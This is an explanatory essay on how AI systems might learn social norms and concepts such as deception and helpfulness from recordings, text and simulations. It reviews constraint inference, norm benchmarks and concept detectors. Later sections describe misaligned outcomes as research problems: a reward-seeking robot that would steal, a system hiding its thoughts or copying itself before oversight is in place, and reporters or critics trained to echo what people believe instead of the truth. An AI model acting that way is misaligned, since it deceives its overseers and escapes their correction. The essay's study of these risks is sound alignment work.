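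The method also needs a limit on what may count as a constraint. If any set of actions qualified, the best explanation would always be that every action nobody took was forbidden. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm therefore adds constraints one at a time. At each step it picks the state, action or feature whose ban would exclude the most remaining probability, and it stops when another ban would barely improve the fit. They prove that the bans chosen this way always exclude at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

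The algorithm was first tested on simulated travellers crossing a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It found most of the constraints from 100 journeys but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Travellers on that route had no reason to make that move, so the ban didn't affect the journeys the algorithm observed.

Then 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred that people were avoiding something in the middle, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. It needed to know how people would walk if nothing were in the way, which the researchers found out by recording people in the same room without the obstacle. This baseline corresponds to the figure of 0.3 in the lawn example. Researchers can't remove a norm against lying to see how people behave without it, though a learner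 might get something similar by comparing communities with different norms.

The obstacle also shows why constraint inference can't identify a norm by itself. If drivers never go above a certain speed, it infers the same constraint whether the cause is a speed limit or a weak engine. The difference between a norm and a physical limit could matter a great deal for a machine with abilities that people lack. In recordings, nobody calls a clinic four hundred times in a minute, perhaps because it is rude or perhaps because nobody can dial that fast. Only the rudeness is a reason for a machine not to do it.

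Later work has extended the technique without removing this limit. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) divides continuous motion into small cells so that the method can handle systems such as a swinging pendulum. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same formulation, including the assumption that the demonstrator respects every constraint. The version in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also penalizes the learner for each constraint it adds, which makes it less likely to infer a ban from a coincidence.

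### How broad the norm is

A learner that has discovered a norm about a lawn still has to decide whether it forbids only walking on the grass or also standing by while somebody else does. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains how people settle this with the "size principle". Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit the examples and one is contained in another, the smaller is more probable.

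The philosopher Joshua May illustrates the principle with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes out below six. Any of the dice could have done this, but it would be very unlikely with a ten-sided die. A six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as a ten-sided one to produce that sequence, since (10/6)¹² ≈ 460.

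The same reasoning applies to the lawn. Suppose that under the broad norm, half of the breaches that people point out would be cases of standing by. If all five breaches a child hears about are people walking on the grass, those examples are 2⁵, or 32, times as likely under the narrow norm as under the broad one. This calculation assumes that the examples are a fair sample of breaches. If people stand by just as often but others rarely notice, the child will infer too narrow a norm.

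*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, describes how participants who saw examples of people breaking a rule by causing a bad outcome extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent a bad outcome. The experimenters had to include omissions among the examples to teach participants that the rule covered them. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough for participants to infer the narrow rule, which forbids only actions. The size principle alone would hardly justify that inference, since one example favours the narrow norm on the lawn by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to forbid actions because they have noticed that most rules do.

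This partly helps with checking plans. Byrnes wants a machine that objects to its own lies, not one that tries to stop lying everywhere, and a learner that follows the size principle will tend towards the narrower aversion. But everyone who breaks a norm in recordings of human life is human, so the smallest hypothesis that fits is that norms apply only to people, and the learner could therefore exempt the machine.

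Human learners seem biased towards treating rules as universal. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children examples of people from one unfamiliar group breaking an invented rule, then asked whether the rule also applied to a second unfamiliar group. Adults and children of seven or eight took the statistics of the examples into account, while children of five or six tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless. Both adults and children judged rules to be universal more often than an unbiased Bayesian model predicted. Designers might need to build a similar bias into a machine.

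Disagreement also helps show how widely a norm applies. *Rational learners and metaethics*, by Ayars and Nichols, reports experiments in which people used the degree of consensus about a moral claim to judge whether it was universally true. May reports that Nichols compares this to an Australian child who learns that July is in winter, then notices that people in films think it is in summer and concludes that the season depends on where you live. A machine that learns from recordings from many countries would have plenty of this evidence.

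A learner can follow all these principles and still learn a bad rule. The blog post objects that moral rules should serve a purpose, and that someone who understands the purpose can notice when a rule fails to serve it. A learner shown only men voting would correctly infer that only men had the right to vote, but would have no reason to ask why. May adds that the evidence in Nichols's theory is mostly what parents and society call a breach, which may not be a good guide to ethics. He attributes much of the change in Americans' attitudes to gay people to their noticing that they were inconsistent in respecting a daughter's relationship while condemning others just like it. Counting examples of breaches would not have led to that change.

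### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

Every method so far has relied on assumptions about how people choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner can't do without them. In one of its examples, the same poker move is consistent with opposite aims. Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think from his confident manner that he holds four tens.

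Watching Alice play more hands cannot, by itself, rule out anything she might want. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Let π be this complete description of her behaviour. The observer explains π by what she wants, R, and her method of choosing, p, which turns what she wants into what she does. R and p fit her behaviour if p(R) = π. For any R, some p will fit, because p could be a method that ignores R and always produces π.

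The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which is the advice known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the explanation. Any explanation that fits can reproduce π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

- Alice wants nothing at all and simply behaves as she does.
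- She wants only to do whatever she is doing, and always succeeds.
- She wants to do anything except what she is doing, and always fails.

Each takes only a line or two of code on top of π. More generally, we can take any sensible explanation of Alice, reverse everything she wants, and have her always pick what she likes least. The result fits her behaviour equally well and is almost as short. If Alice goes to the dentist, for example, the explanation that she wants to go is about as simple by this measure as the explanation that she dreads going and always chooses what she likes least.

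Simplicity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and their results apply only to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, mainly because it has to include a person's biases in detail. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The trick of reversing everything doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the right explanation.

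A machine that didn't know what people wanted could not rely on caution either. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work, show that whatever the machine does, people might want something that would make its shortfall at least half of the worst possible.

### What norm learners assume

Norm learners avoid this result because they use more than behaviour and simplicity. They are built on the assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them, which rules out the patient who always picks the worst way to avoid the dentist. Oldenburg and Tan's learner is also given what the other agents want and which norms are possible. Scobee and Sastry's requires a reward and a set of possible constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions" and think people share many of them, because people often agree about one another's motives.

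Assuming that norms are shared also helps the learner distinguish them from personal tastes. One stranger who walks around a lawn may enjoy the longer route, but forty strangers are unlikely to share that taste, so something they have in common is probably keeping them off the grass. That could be a norm or a shared circumstance, such as mud. To tell these apart, the learner needs either a good world model or evidence of sanctions.

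The learner also has to interpret sanctions. A man who shouts at someone on the lawn may be enforcing a norm, greeting a friend, or warning her about the sprinkler. To tell these apart, the learner could use examples of disapproval labeled by designers, or assumptions drawn from text. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using a language model to estimate in advance which norms are likely, and language-model agents already have such expectations from their training.

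These assumptions are enough to find most of the real norms, along with many false ones, in a small simulated world where researchers supply the aims and the candidate norms. They are not yet enough for recordings of human life, because nobody has supplied equivalent aims and candidate norms for those.

Still, the underdetermination result is a smaller problem for learning norms than for learning values. If a norm is whatever a group's approval and disapproval encourage, as Leibo and colleagues define it, the learner has to recognise disapproval and predict when it will occur, but doesn't have to know what anyone ultimately wants. Disapproval is largely behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict behaviour perfectly.

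A plan check has to predict how people would react if they knew the truth. A receptionist who believes a patient's invented toothache won't scold him, so a detector trained to predict scoldings would approve the lie. Ordinary footage seldom shows how she would react if she knew, but films and soap operas often show such reactions because a character nearly always discovers the lie.

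## What do current models learn about norms and helping by watching?

Oldenburg and Tan gave their learner the other agents' goals and a list of 68 possible norms. A large AI model gets no such list, but its training on large amounts of text, and often images, has already taught it norms such as queuing. Researchers have tested such models in two ways. Some show a model a scene and ask what somebody in it should do, which mostly tests norms the model learned in training. Others place the model in a community with a rule it can't have encountered before, to test whether it can learn the rule by watching.

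### Questions about filmed scenes

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, on clips from Ego4D, a collection of about 3,000 hours of video filmed by people wearing cameras. In one clip, somebody's boot is stuck in the mud, and the model has to choose what the camera wearer should do next. Stepping into the mud to help is cooperative, but the wearer may get stuck too. Taking another route is safe but unhelpful. The correct answer is to go to dry ground and let the person use the wearer's body as an anchor.

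They made the questions in four steps.

1. They picked clips that covered many combinations of setting and activity.
2. A model wrote four possible actions for each clip, with a justification for each. One action suited the scene. The other three suited altered versions of it, so they sounded plausible. The fifth option was "none of the above".
3. Other models removed questions with unworkable answers and questions that a model could answer without the clip.
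4. Two people checked each remaining answer, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

This left 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos. For each question, the model has to choose the best action, choose the best justification for it, and list every sensible action. The list is scored by how much it overlaps with the people's list.

| Who answers, and from what | Best action and justification both right (%) | Best action right (%) | Overlap on sensible actions (%) |
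|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4 | 92.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from video | 53.9 | 61.4 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o, from video | 39.8 | 45.1 | 59.6 |
| o3-mini, from a written description | 41.5 | 45.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o, from the question alone | 17.7 | 19.9 | 55.9 |
| Always the same option | 25.3 | 25.3 | 40.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on getting both the action and the justification right. Its score was higher, 64.7%, on 200 questions that five people had checked, so disputable answers may explain part of its shortfall.

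The last column matters most for checking plans against a concept, because the check must recognise every acceptable plan, not just the best one. GPT-4o scored almost as well on this part without the clip as with it. Apparently it could rule out rude or reckless actions from their wording, but the clip did little to help it judge whether an action suited the scene.

Rezaei and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attribute over 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and under 25% to poor perception. Most often, a model misjudged which actions were sensible. Models also put the wrong norm first, such as politeness before safety, though less often. These mistakes made up a larger share of the errors of better performers, including people. But norm errors are hard to separate from misreadings of the scene. In one of their examples, o3-mini chose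 to hold on to a railing that wasn't there, which is more a misreading of the scene than a mistake about norms.

GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when it also received the five most similar cases from the collection, but only to 41.3% when it received random ones. The test gives models still frames without sound, so spoken objections can't help them. All the annotators were from the United States.

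### Newer models and disputed answers

*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on 543 of these questions, all about clips in which someone other than the wearer is doing something. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set. But GPT-4o also scored higher on this subset (56.7%) than on the full set (45.1%), so the subset or the test conditions were probably easier. Gemini 3 Flash's higher score is therefore weak evidence of progress.

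They then replaced "none of the above" with something another person in the clip was doing. Gemini 3 Flash chose that action more than half the time, and its accuracy fell to 32.4%. When the replacement came from an unrelated clip, the model's accuracy was 62.6%. The model evidently mistook what someone else in the scene was doing for what the wearer should do.

Jung and colleagues created 1,000 more questions to measure this confusion, using ordinary photographs that show no part of the person behind the camera. In one, the camera is behind home plate at a baseball game, so the right answer is what the umpire should do. Copying the batter is clearly wrong, because only one player can bat at a time. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right answer was to watch or listen, but 50.9% when it was to do something more active. One person who answered 200 of the questions scored 94.5% overall.

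Training on more first-person video lowered the average score of five open models from 29.9% to 18.2%, perhaps because such video usually shows the camera wearer's hands, which let a model answer without working out whose viewpoint it has. Training on questions like those in the test raised the score of one model, Qwen3.5, from 29.0% to 75.2%. An AI dental assistant that learned from recordings of telephone calls would likewise have to know whether it was the patient or the receptionist.

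In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review the answers in *EGONORMIA*. The reviewers often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers neglected safety and coordination. In one clip, the camera wearer is mowing a lawn, and the answer marked correct is to rake up the clippings next. The reviewers thought the wearer should finish the strip first.

In their own test, models receive no options. Each model proposes actions and links them to reasons and to visible facts. The scorer compares these with an annotated answer and computes

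R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

where A measures how well the proposed actions match, F how well the facts match, and S whether the model has linked the right facts and reasons to each action. Each runs from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies them, a model that describes the scene perfectly but proposes no matching action scores zero.

GPT-5.2 did best of the 12 models, with an average of 0.385. Most of the models were better at reporting facts than at finding the annotators' actions. For example, in a badminton clip where the wearer is holding out the shuttlecock to a nearby player, Qwen3-VL-8B proposed serving it over the net, which suits badminton but not that moment.

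A model loses marks for a sensible action that the annotators didn't list, so these scores are not percentages of competence. People lose marks in the same way. When three people each proposed an action for 30 of the clips, their average score for matching the annotated actions was only 0.257, which shows how much a low score can reflect legitimate disagreement. All 12 models averaged more than that on the full set, but Li and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison.

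### Learning a norm that nobody has written down

None of these tests shows whether a model can learn a new norm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *NormGym*. Hadfield, who has argued that machines need this ability, was one of the project's two senior researchers.

The test puts six to ten agents on a grid laid out as a café, a shop or something similar. The model controls a newcomer with an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Simple programs control the other agents. In each run, one hidden norm from a set of 50 applies to all the agents. Some norms say which door or area agents may use. Others require a rhythm of moving and waiting or a zigzag queue, or reserve seats for agents with a certain shirt colour. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Agents can physically break the norm, but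 any that do immediately get a red X that everyone can see.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the community and writes down its best guess at the norm after each one. The researchers then freeze its final guess and give it new errands on which the shortest route would break the norm. It succeeds only if it finishes an errand without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Errands finished without a breach (%) |
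|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 |
| Four smaller open models | 0 to 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0 |

The errands were easy for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was discovering the norms, and it could usually follow the ones it knew. The human figure uses the best result for each of 25 norms, so it shows that the test can be solved but not how well a typical person would do.

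The newcomer can learn from its own breaches, other agents' breaches, and other agents' compliance. The models' guesses improved most after their own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after compliance. Li and colleagues conclude that models rely only on their own breaches, which slightly overstates what they measured. Most human participants said they relied either on watching others or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

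In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly guessed that agents must keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. It kept this guess for 56 steps. During those steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken such a norm, and none of those moves got a red X. The model dropped the guess only when it got a red X itself.

In this world every breach gets a red X, so a single unpunished move disproved the guess. Even if the model assumed that only one breach in ten was punished, the probability that 173 independent breaches would all go unpunished is 0.9¹⁷³, or about 1 in 80 million. The test's design may explain part of the failure, because the model's prompt kept a permanent record of breaches but only the last ten steps of everything else, which dropped most of the evidence from compliance. But ten steps would still have contained about thirty of the unpunished moves on average.

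However, the models were not simply copying the other agents. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, the researchers gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. A learner in the dentist's waiting room would have to make the same distinction, but the model was punished for some things and not others, and silent footage seldom offers that evidence.

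They also tried to teach the ability to a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it on 33 of the norms, and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it finished 0% of errands without a breach. Training it to choose permissible actions raised this share to 2.0%, training it to judge whether other agents' actions were permissible left it at zero, and doing both raised it to 13.7%. The combined training also raised the share of goals it reached from 23.5% to 44.1%. But the model still almost never revised its guess after watching others. The result is weak evidence about larger models, which might respond better to such training.

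This is a problem for learning norms from recordings, because a recording contains only other people's behavior. *NormGym* is also easier than real life in that its norms never change and its sanctions are immediate and unmistakable.

### Recognising help

People see helping even in the movements of simple shapes. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a 90-second animation of three shapes moving about. Nearly everyone who watches it describes the shapes as having desires, feelings and morals.

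*Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), explains such judgments by inverse planning, which reverses the usual process of finding actions to achieve a goal. It uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions, much as the learner at the lawn inferred a norm.

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) illustrates the method with a piece of cheese that is trying to reach a destination and a robot strong enough to push the cheese. If the cheese earns a reward r, the robot earns a bonus of ρ × r, where ρ describes the robot's attitude. The robot is helping if ρ is positive, hindering if ρ is negative, and indifferent if ρ is zero.

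Suppose the cheese gains 10 by reaching its goal but can't get there alone, and the robot loses 1 by pushing it. The robot is equally likely to be helpful (ρ = 0.5), indifferent (ρ = 0) or hostile (ρ = −0.5). It can push or do nothing, and it chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to that option's value to the robot.

| Attitude | Value of pushing | Probability of pushing | Probability of the attitude after a push |
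|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Indifferent | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Hostile | −0.5 × 10 − 1 = −6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

One push makes it likely that the robot is helping. If the robot had its own reason to push, such as cheese blocking its way, the push would be much weaker evidence of help, because an indifferent robot would push too. The method can therefore distinguish help from an accident that benefits somebody. It can also recognise a failed attempt to help, because it infers what the agent was trying to do.

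This requires a lot of computation and prior knowledge. The observer needs a list of possible goals and a model of how each agent would pursue them. Two agents, each with ten possible goals and three possible attitudes, already give 900 combinations. *PHASE* (2021) applies inverse planning to animated shapes that obey physical laws, and its method also has to infer properties such as each agent's strength. Hindering is especially hard to interpret. Once two shapes are pushing against each other, the hindered one's goal is often unclear unless the animation has already shown it pursuing that goal undisturbed.

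A network can learn directly from labelled examples which patterns of movement people call friendly or hostile. Once trained, it doesn't have to simulate hundreds of possible explanations. SocialGNN, which Malik and Isik presented in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* (2023), represents the agents and the connections between them as a graph. It predicts people's judgments well for both animations and natural videos, without modelling the agents' goals.

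Its weakness is that it learns what people say about a scene, and people can be wrong. A confidence trickster who carries an old man's shopping home looks just like a kind neighbour. Inverse planning could at least assign some probability to the goal of finding out where the man keeps his money, if somebody has included it in the list of possible goals. A detector for "I am being helpful" would need to tell the trickster from the neighbour, and neither method has been shown to do this in ordinary footage.

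### What models know from text

Language models do much better when someone has already described the situation in words. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues tested whether models could predict how appropriate people would find 555 everyday situations on average. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any individual participant's judgments.

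Perceiving a norm in a scene is a different task from predicting such an average. Somebody who writes "reading a newspaper in church" has already picked out the two facts that matter. An assistant with a camera would have to notice them among everything else in the scene. It would also have to recognise whether the service had started, because reading a newspaper might be acceptable beforehand. An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. If half of a group rates a joke 1 out of 9 and the other half rates it 9, a prediction of 5 matches the average exactly but doesn't match anyone's rating.

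Text also has gaps, because people seldom write down what everybody can see. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tests language models on written descriptions of physical situations in which a norm determines what a speaker is referring to. For example, a guest who asks for "a glass" presumably doesn't mean the one with lipstick on it. The paper finds that models lack much of the necessary understanding, and suggests that too few texts describe such situations.

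Stories may offer a compromise between labelled examples and raw video. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison consider a robot that has to fetch a prescription. If the robot is rewarded only for getting the medicine, stealing may be the quickest way to earn the reward. They propose collecting many simple stories about going to the pharmacy, extracting the usual sequence of events, and rewarding the robot for behaving like the characters. Most characters wait in line and pay, so the robot learns to do the same.

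This works because people who write such stories include steps they would never think to list as rules. The steps are also in words, so the learner doesn't have to identify a queue from pixels. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020), by Nahian, Frazier, Harrison and Riedl, uses an even plainer source, *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic in which one boy always behaves badly and the other always behaves well. The researchers trained text classifiers on the comic. Each episode shows a breach next to the proper conduct, which a security camera would rarely capture.

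But the comic is so clear because its writers have already decided which boy is right. A system that learns from it acquires their judgments, much as it would from labels. A system can also learn little from stories about familiar errands about how to run errands no human has run. A robot that imitates the usual sequence might reject a sensible shortcut only because no character took it.

### Which abilities rest on observation

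| Ability | Models that show it | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting average ratings of conduct | GPT-4.5, better than individual people | Text |
| Choosing a suitable action in a filmed scene | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, in part | Silent frames and written options |
| Recognising help and hindrance | Inverse planners and SocialGNN | Mostly animated shapes, some natural video |
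| Inferring an unfamiliar norm | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about half the time | A simulated community, including sanctions on the model itself |
| Inferring a norm from others' compliance | None of the language models tested | A simulated community |

Byrnes's proposal would benefit most from the ability in the last row, because ordinary recordings mostly show people complying with norms. Designers could partly make up for its absence by taking the norms from text and using video only to teach a system to recognise when they apply. A detector built this way would probably include the norm that patients shouldn't lie to receptionists, but it would be less likely to include the customs of one clinic, such as leaving the chair by the radiator for whoever has just had a tooth out.

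## Has the system learned the intended concept, and does it cover its own conduct?

The dental assistant's designers might label a thousand hours of film for deception, train a detector on the labels, and find that it agrees with the annotators on films they had held back. The detector may have learned what deception is, or it may have learned cues that often accompany deception in films, such as a change in the music or a later scene in which someone discovers the lie. Even if it has learned the right concept, it learned it from human liars, so it might give a low deception score to a plan in which the liar is software.

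### How a detector gets its concept

While the system watches a film, its world model is in some internal state at every moment, which one can write as a long list of numbers, h. Annotators mark each second with a 1 if somebody is deceiving somebody and with a 0 if not. The simplest kind of detector, which researchers call a linear probe, multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

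D(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until D(h) is close to 1 in the seconds marked 1 and close to 0 in the others. A detector can also be a larger network, and Byrnes suspects that size helps. He thinks the part of the human brain that evaluates thoughts has vastly more neurons than the part that predicts when to salivate, and that this makes it far more accurate. A detector of any size can use anything in h that correlates with the marks, even if the annotators didn't have it in mind.

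The detector may gradually stop working if the designers freeze its weights, because the meaning of the numbers in h can change as the world model keeps learning.

Designers can use a phrase instead of labels by looking for the activity that appears in the system when a character says the phrase. *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes a variation on Byrnes's 2023 plan in which designers ask the system to think about human flourishing, freeze it while it does so, and put high weights on whatever units are active. This saves a lot of annotation, but it relies on the system thinking about the right thing when asked.

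The approach also depends on timing. The system has to know enough about people to have the concept, but it must not yet be able to hide its thoughts or make backup copies of itself. Byrnes hopes the system will gain this understanding long before it is able to resist. He suggests keeping it isolated in the meantime, or letting it only watch and predict.

### Other things that fit the labels

Byrnes raised an objection to his own plan. The activity that appears when a character says "human flourishing" might be the system's concept of a person saying those words, or of a person saying them in a video, rather than of human flourishing itself. Second-by-second labels could lead to the same mistake. Each concept in this table fits the labels on the two film scenes, but only one would catch the assistant's lie.

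| What the detector may have learned | Alice lies to Bob in a film | Bob misdirects Alice by mistake | The assistant plans to invent a toothache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody means to make another person believe something false | High | Low | High |
| The music has turned sinister | High | Low | Low |
| Somebody is telling a lie that will come out | High | Low | Low |
| Somebody on a screen is lying | High | Low | Low |
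| A human being is lying | High | Low | Low |

Designers can mute the films to rule out that the detector is responding to the music. To rule out that it has learned "a lie that will come out" instead of "a lie", they need films in which the liar gets away with it, and those may be scarce. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 labelled lies come out by the end of the film. A detector for lies that will come out then disagrees with the annotators about only 20 of them. If the annotators also mislabelled 30 scenes through boredom, the designers could easily mistake those 20 disagreements for more labelling errors. The detector would look 98% accurate but would miss the lies that never come out, which are the ones that matter most.

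Byrnes would check a candidate concept by studying when it is active and what it connects to. He has also floated the idea of training 30,000 extra detectors, one for every word in the dictionary, whose outputs would go to the programmers and have no effect on the system's decisions. The programmers would then notice if the deception detector rose and fell with the one for "violin". He doesn't know how much computation this would take, and the extra detectors could also learn lookalikes of their intended concepts. Still, it seems unlikely that all of them would go wrong in ways that hid one another's mistakes.

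The lookalike "on a screen" is a problem because a system that has only watched videos has had no reason to treat the world outside them as more real than the world inside them. Byrnes thinks it particularly important that the system treat the real world as real and YouTube as not. That might require some training with a robot body, which would be slow and expensive, and less careful competitors could skip it.

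### Faces, voices and tanks

The oldest published version of the idea, in Bill Hibbard's *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), ran into the problem that a machine can learn something that only resembles the intended concept. The book proposed that designers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The designers would then build what these machines learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded the more powerful machines and unhappiness punished them.

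Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard found this unfair. He answered that by the time anybody could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than we do, and would hardly be fooled by something that wouldn't fool a person.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a system's accuracy doesn't show that it has learned the intended concept. He retold an old story, possibly invented, in which army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. It did well on new photographs, but the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. "Tank" and "cloudy" fitted the photographs equally well, just as "a happy person" and "a thing shaped like a smile" may fit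 every example that Hibbard's machine learns from. Making the machine more powerful would not steer it towards the concept its designers had in mind. The designers think of happiness as one simple category because their own minds sort the cases effortlessly.

Hibbard was right about recognition. Current image models can distinguish a face from a drawing of one, and training on examples of drawings would have fixed that confusion anyway. But a system that recognises expressions perfectly may still not recognise happiness. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that someone who can't tell a genuine smile from a pained one can only care about the upward curve of the lips, whatever he believes he cares about. People have often smiled for a camera despite a toothache, and an annotator who sees only the smile will label it as happiness. Better recognition would make a model reproduce that wrong label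 more faithfully.

### Natural categories and pointers

The tank story may make the situation sound worse than it is. The network learned only from a small set of photographs, whereas Byrnes's system would have a rich world model before anyone showed it a label. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, based a hopeful argument on this difference in *Alignment by Default* (2020). He argued that some categories are natural, meaning that almost any good learner will find them because they make the world easier to predict. If human values are such a category, a system trained on enough unlabelled data will already contain something close to them, and a modest number of labels might be enough to pick it out. Wentworth put the chance of AI turning out well in this way at about 10%.

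In a later exchange with Byrnes, he used daytime as an example. Somebody who measures the light outside her house and finds it bright can be fairly sure that it is also bright outside her office. The same information turns up in a great many places at once, and "daytime" is the name for what they share. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the measurements and Λ is whether it is day, then roughly

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × P(x₂ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)

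so that, once a learner knows it is day, one reading adds almost nothing to its prediction of the others. A learner that lacked the concept would have to keep track of thousands of correlations one by one.

Deception seems to have some of this structure. If a film character is lying to Bob, that one fact explains his story, his remarks to an accomplice, the drawer he hides the letter in and his alarm when Bob walks towards it. So a system that predicts films well probably has something like the concept of deception. It is less certain to have a concept of helpfulness. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Simon Skade accepts that any mind looking at the Earth would come up with "tree", but suspects that love and laughter are harder for a mind without the brain circuits for them, and that kindness, helpfulness and honour are less natural than people assume. Researchers who examine neural networks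 have found activity that corresponds to particular people or to the Golden Gate Bridge, along with a great deal that they can't interpret. Skade points out that they may not have found the right way to look. Alternatively, networks may divide up the world differently, and a detector for helpfulness might then be responding to unrelated cues that happen to match the labels.

Wentworth himself described an obstacle to his hope, which he called the pointers problem. People care about things in their own picture of the world, such as whether a friend is loyal, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. We use a label to point to one of those things, but the system's world model may contain nothing that matches it. A model that predicted every atom in the dental clinic perfectly might have no single item for "the receptionist has been misled".

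Byrnes considered matching the system's world model against one that people can read, such as Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge with hundreds of thousands of labelled concepts. He expected a rough match at best, with many items on one side corresponding to many on the other and gaps on both. But he was somewhat encouraged that programs can learn to translate between two languages without any translated sentences to learn from, apparently because the words of each language relate to one another in similar ways. Two world models might line up for the same reason. He had only "the faintest glimmer of hope" that anyone could prove anything about a system's motives this way, though a good match could be enough for checking plans, even without proof.

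If the natural-category argument is right and the system has a clean concept of deception, it will also have clean concepts of seeming honest, of getting caught, and of what annotators are likely to write, because those help predict people too. The argument gives good reason to expect the system to have the intended concept, but much less reason to expect training to select it over these related ones.

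### What a person would say

One of those neighbours has had more attention than the rest. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and fixes a picture of it in front of the lens, so the owners still see a diamond. The system's world model contains the theft, because it predicted what the thief would do.

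The owners want to train a "reporter", a component that reads the world model and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases in which they are sure of the answer. A reporter could pass every test by translating the world model's contents into plain language, or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe and giving that as its answer. The two methods give the same answer whenever people can tell what is going on, and those are the only cases people can label. They give different answers about the fake picture, the sort of case the owners built the reporter for.

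A concept detector is a reporter that answers a single question. Film labels put it in a somewhat better position than the reporter in the vault, because the viewer of a film often learns what the characters don't. Annotators could watch a film about a confidence trick to the end and then label the opening scene, in which everybody seems sincere. A detector that reproduced their judgement, rather than a first impression of the scene, would get it right, but it would still fail on a lie that no amount of watching could reveal.

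What people believe can even match the labels better than the truth does. Skade gives the example of a chatbot whose trainers reward answers that strike them as honest. Inside the system, a component called the critic learns to predict the reward. It could compare the proposed answer with what the system believes, which would amount to a preference for honesty, or with what the user believes. Neither comparison is much harder to learn than the other, because a system that predicts how people will respond needs both and so probably has them already. Suppose the user is right about 95 questions in 100 and rewards whatever she believes. Comparing answers with the system's own beliefs predicts her reward 95 times, while comparing them with her beliefs predicts it every time. Training would gradually strengthen the critic's reliance on her beliefs and weaken its reliance on the system's own.

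Skade warns that real training would be messier than this, and he excludes current language models, which start out by imitating human reasoning. The argument also depends on the labels being wrong in a predictable way, as they are when annotators fail to notice something. Random mistakes cancel out, and a detector can't learn from them.

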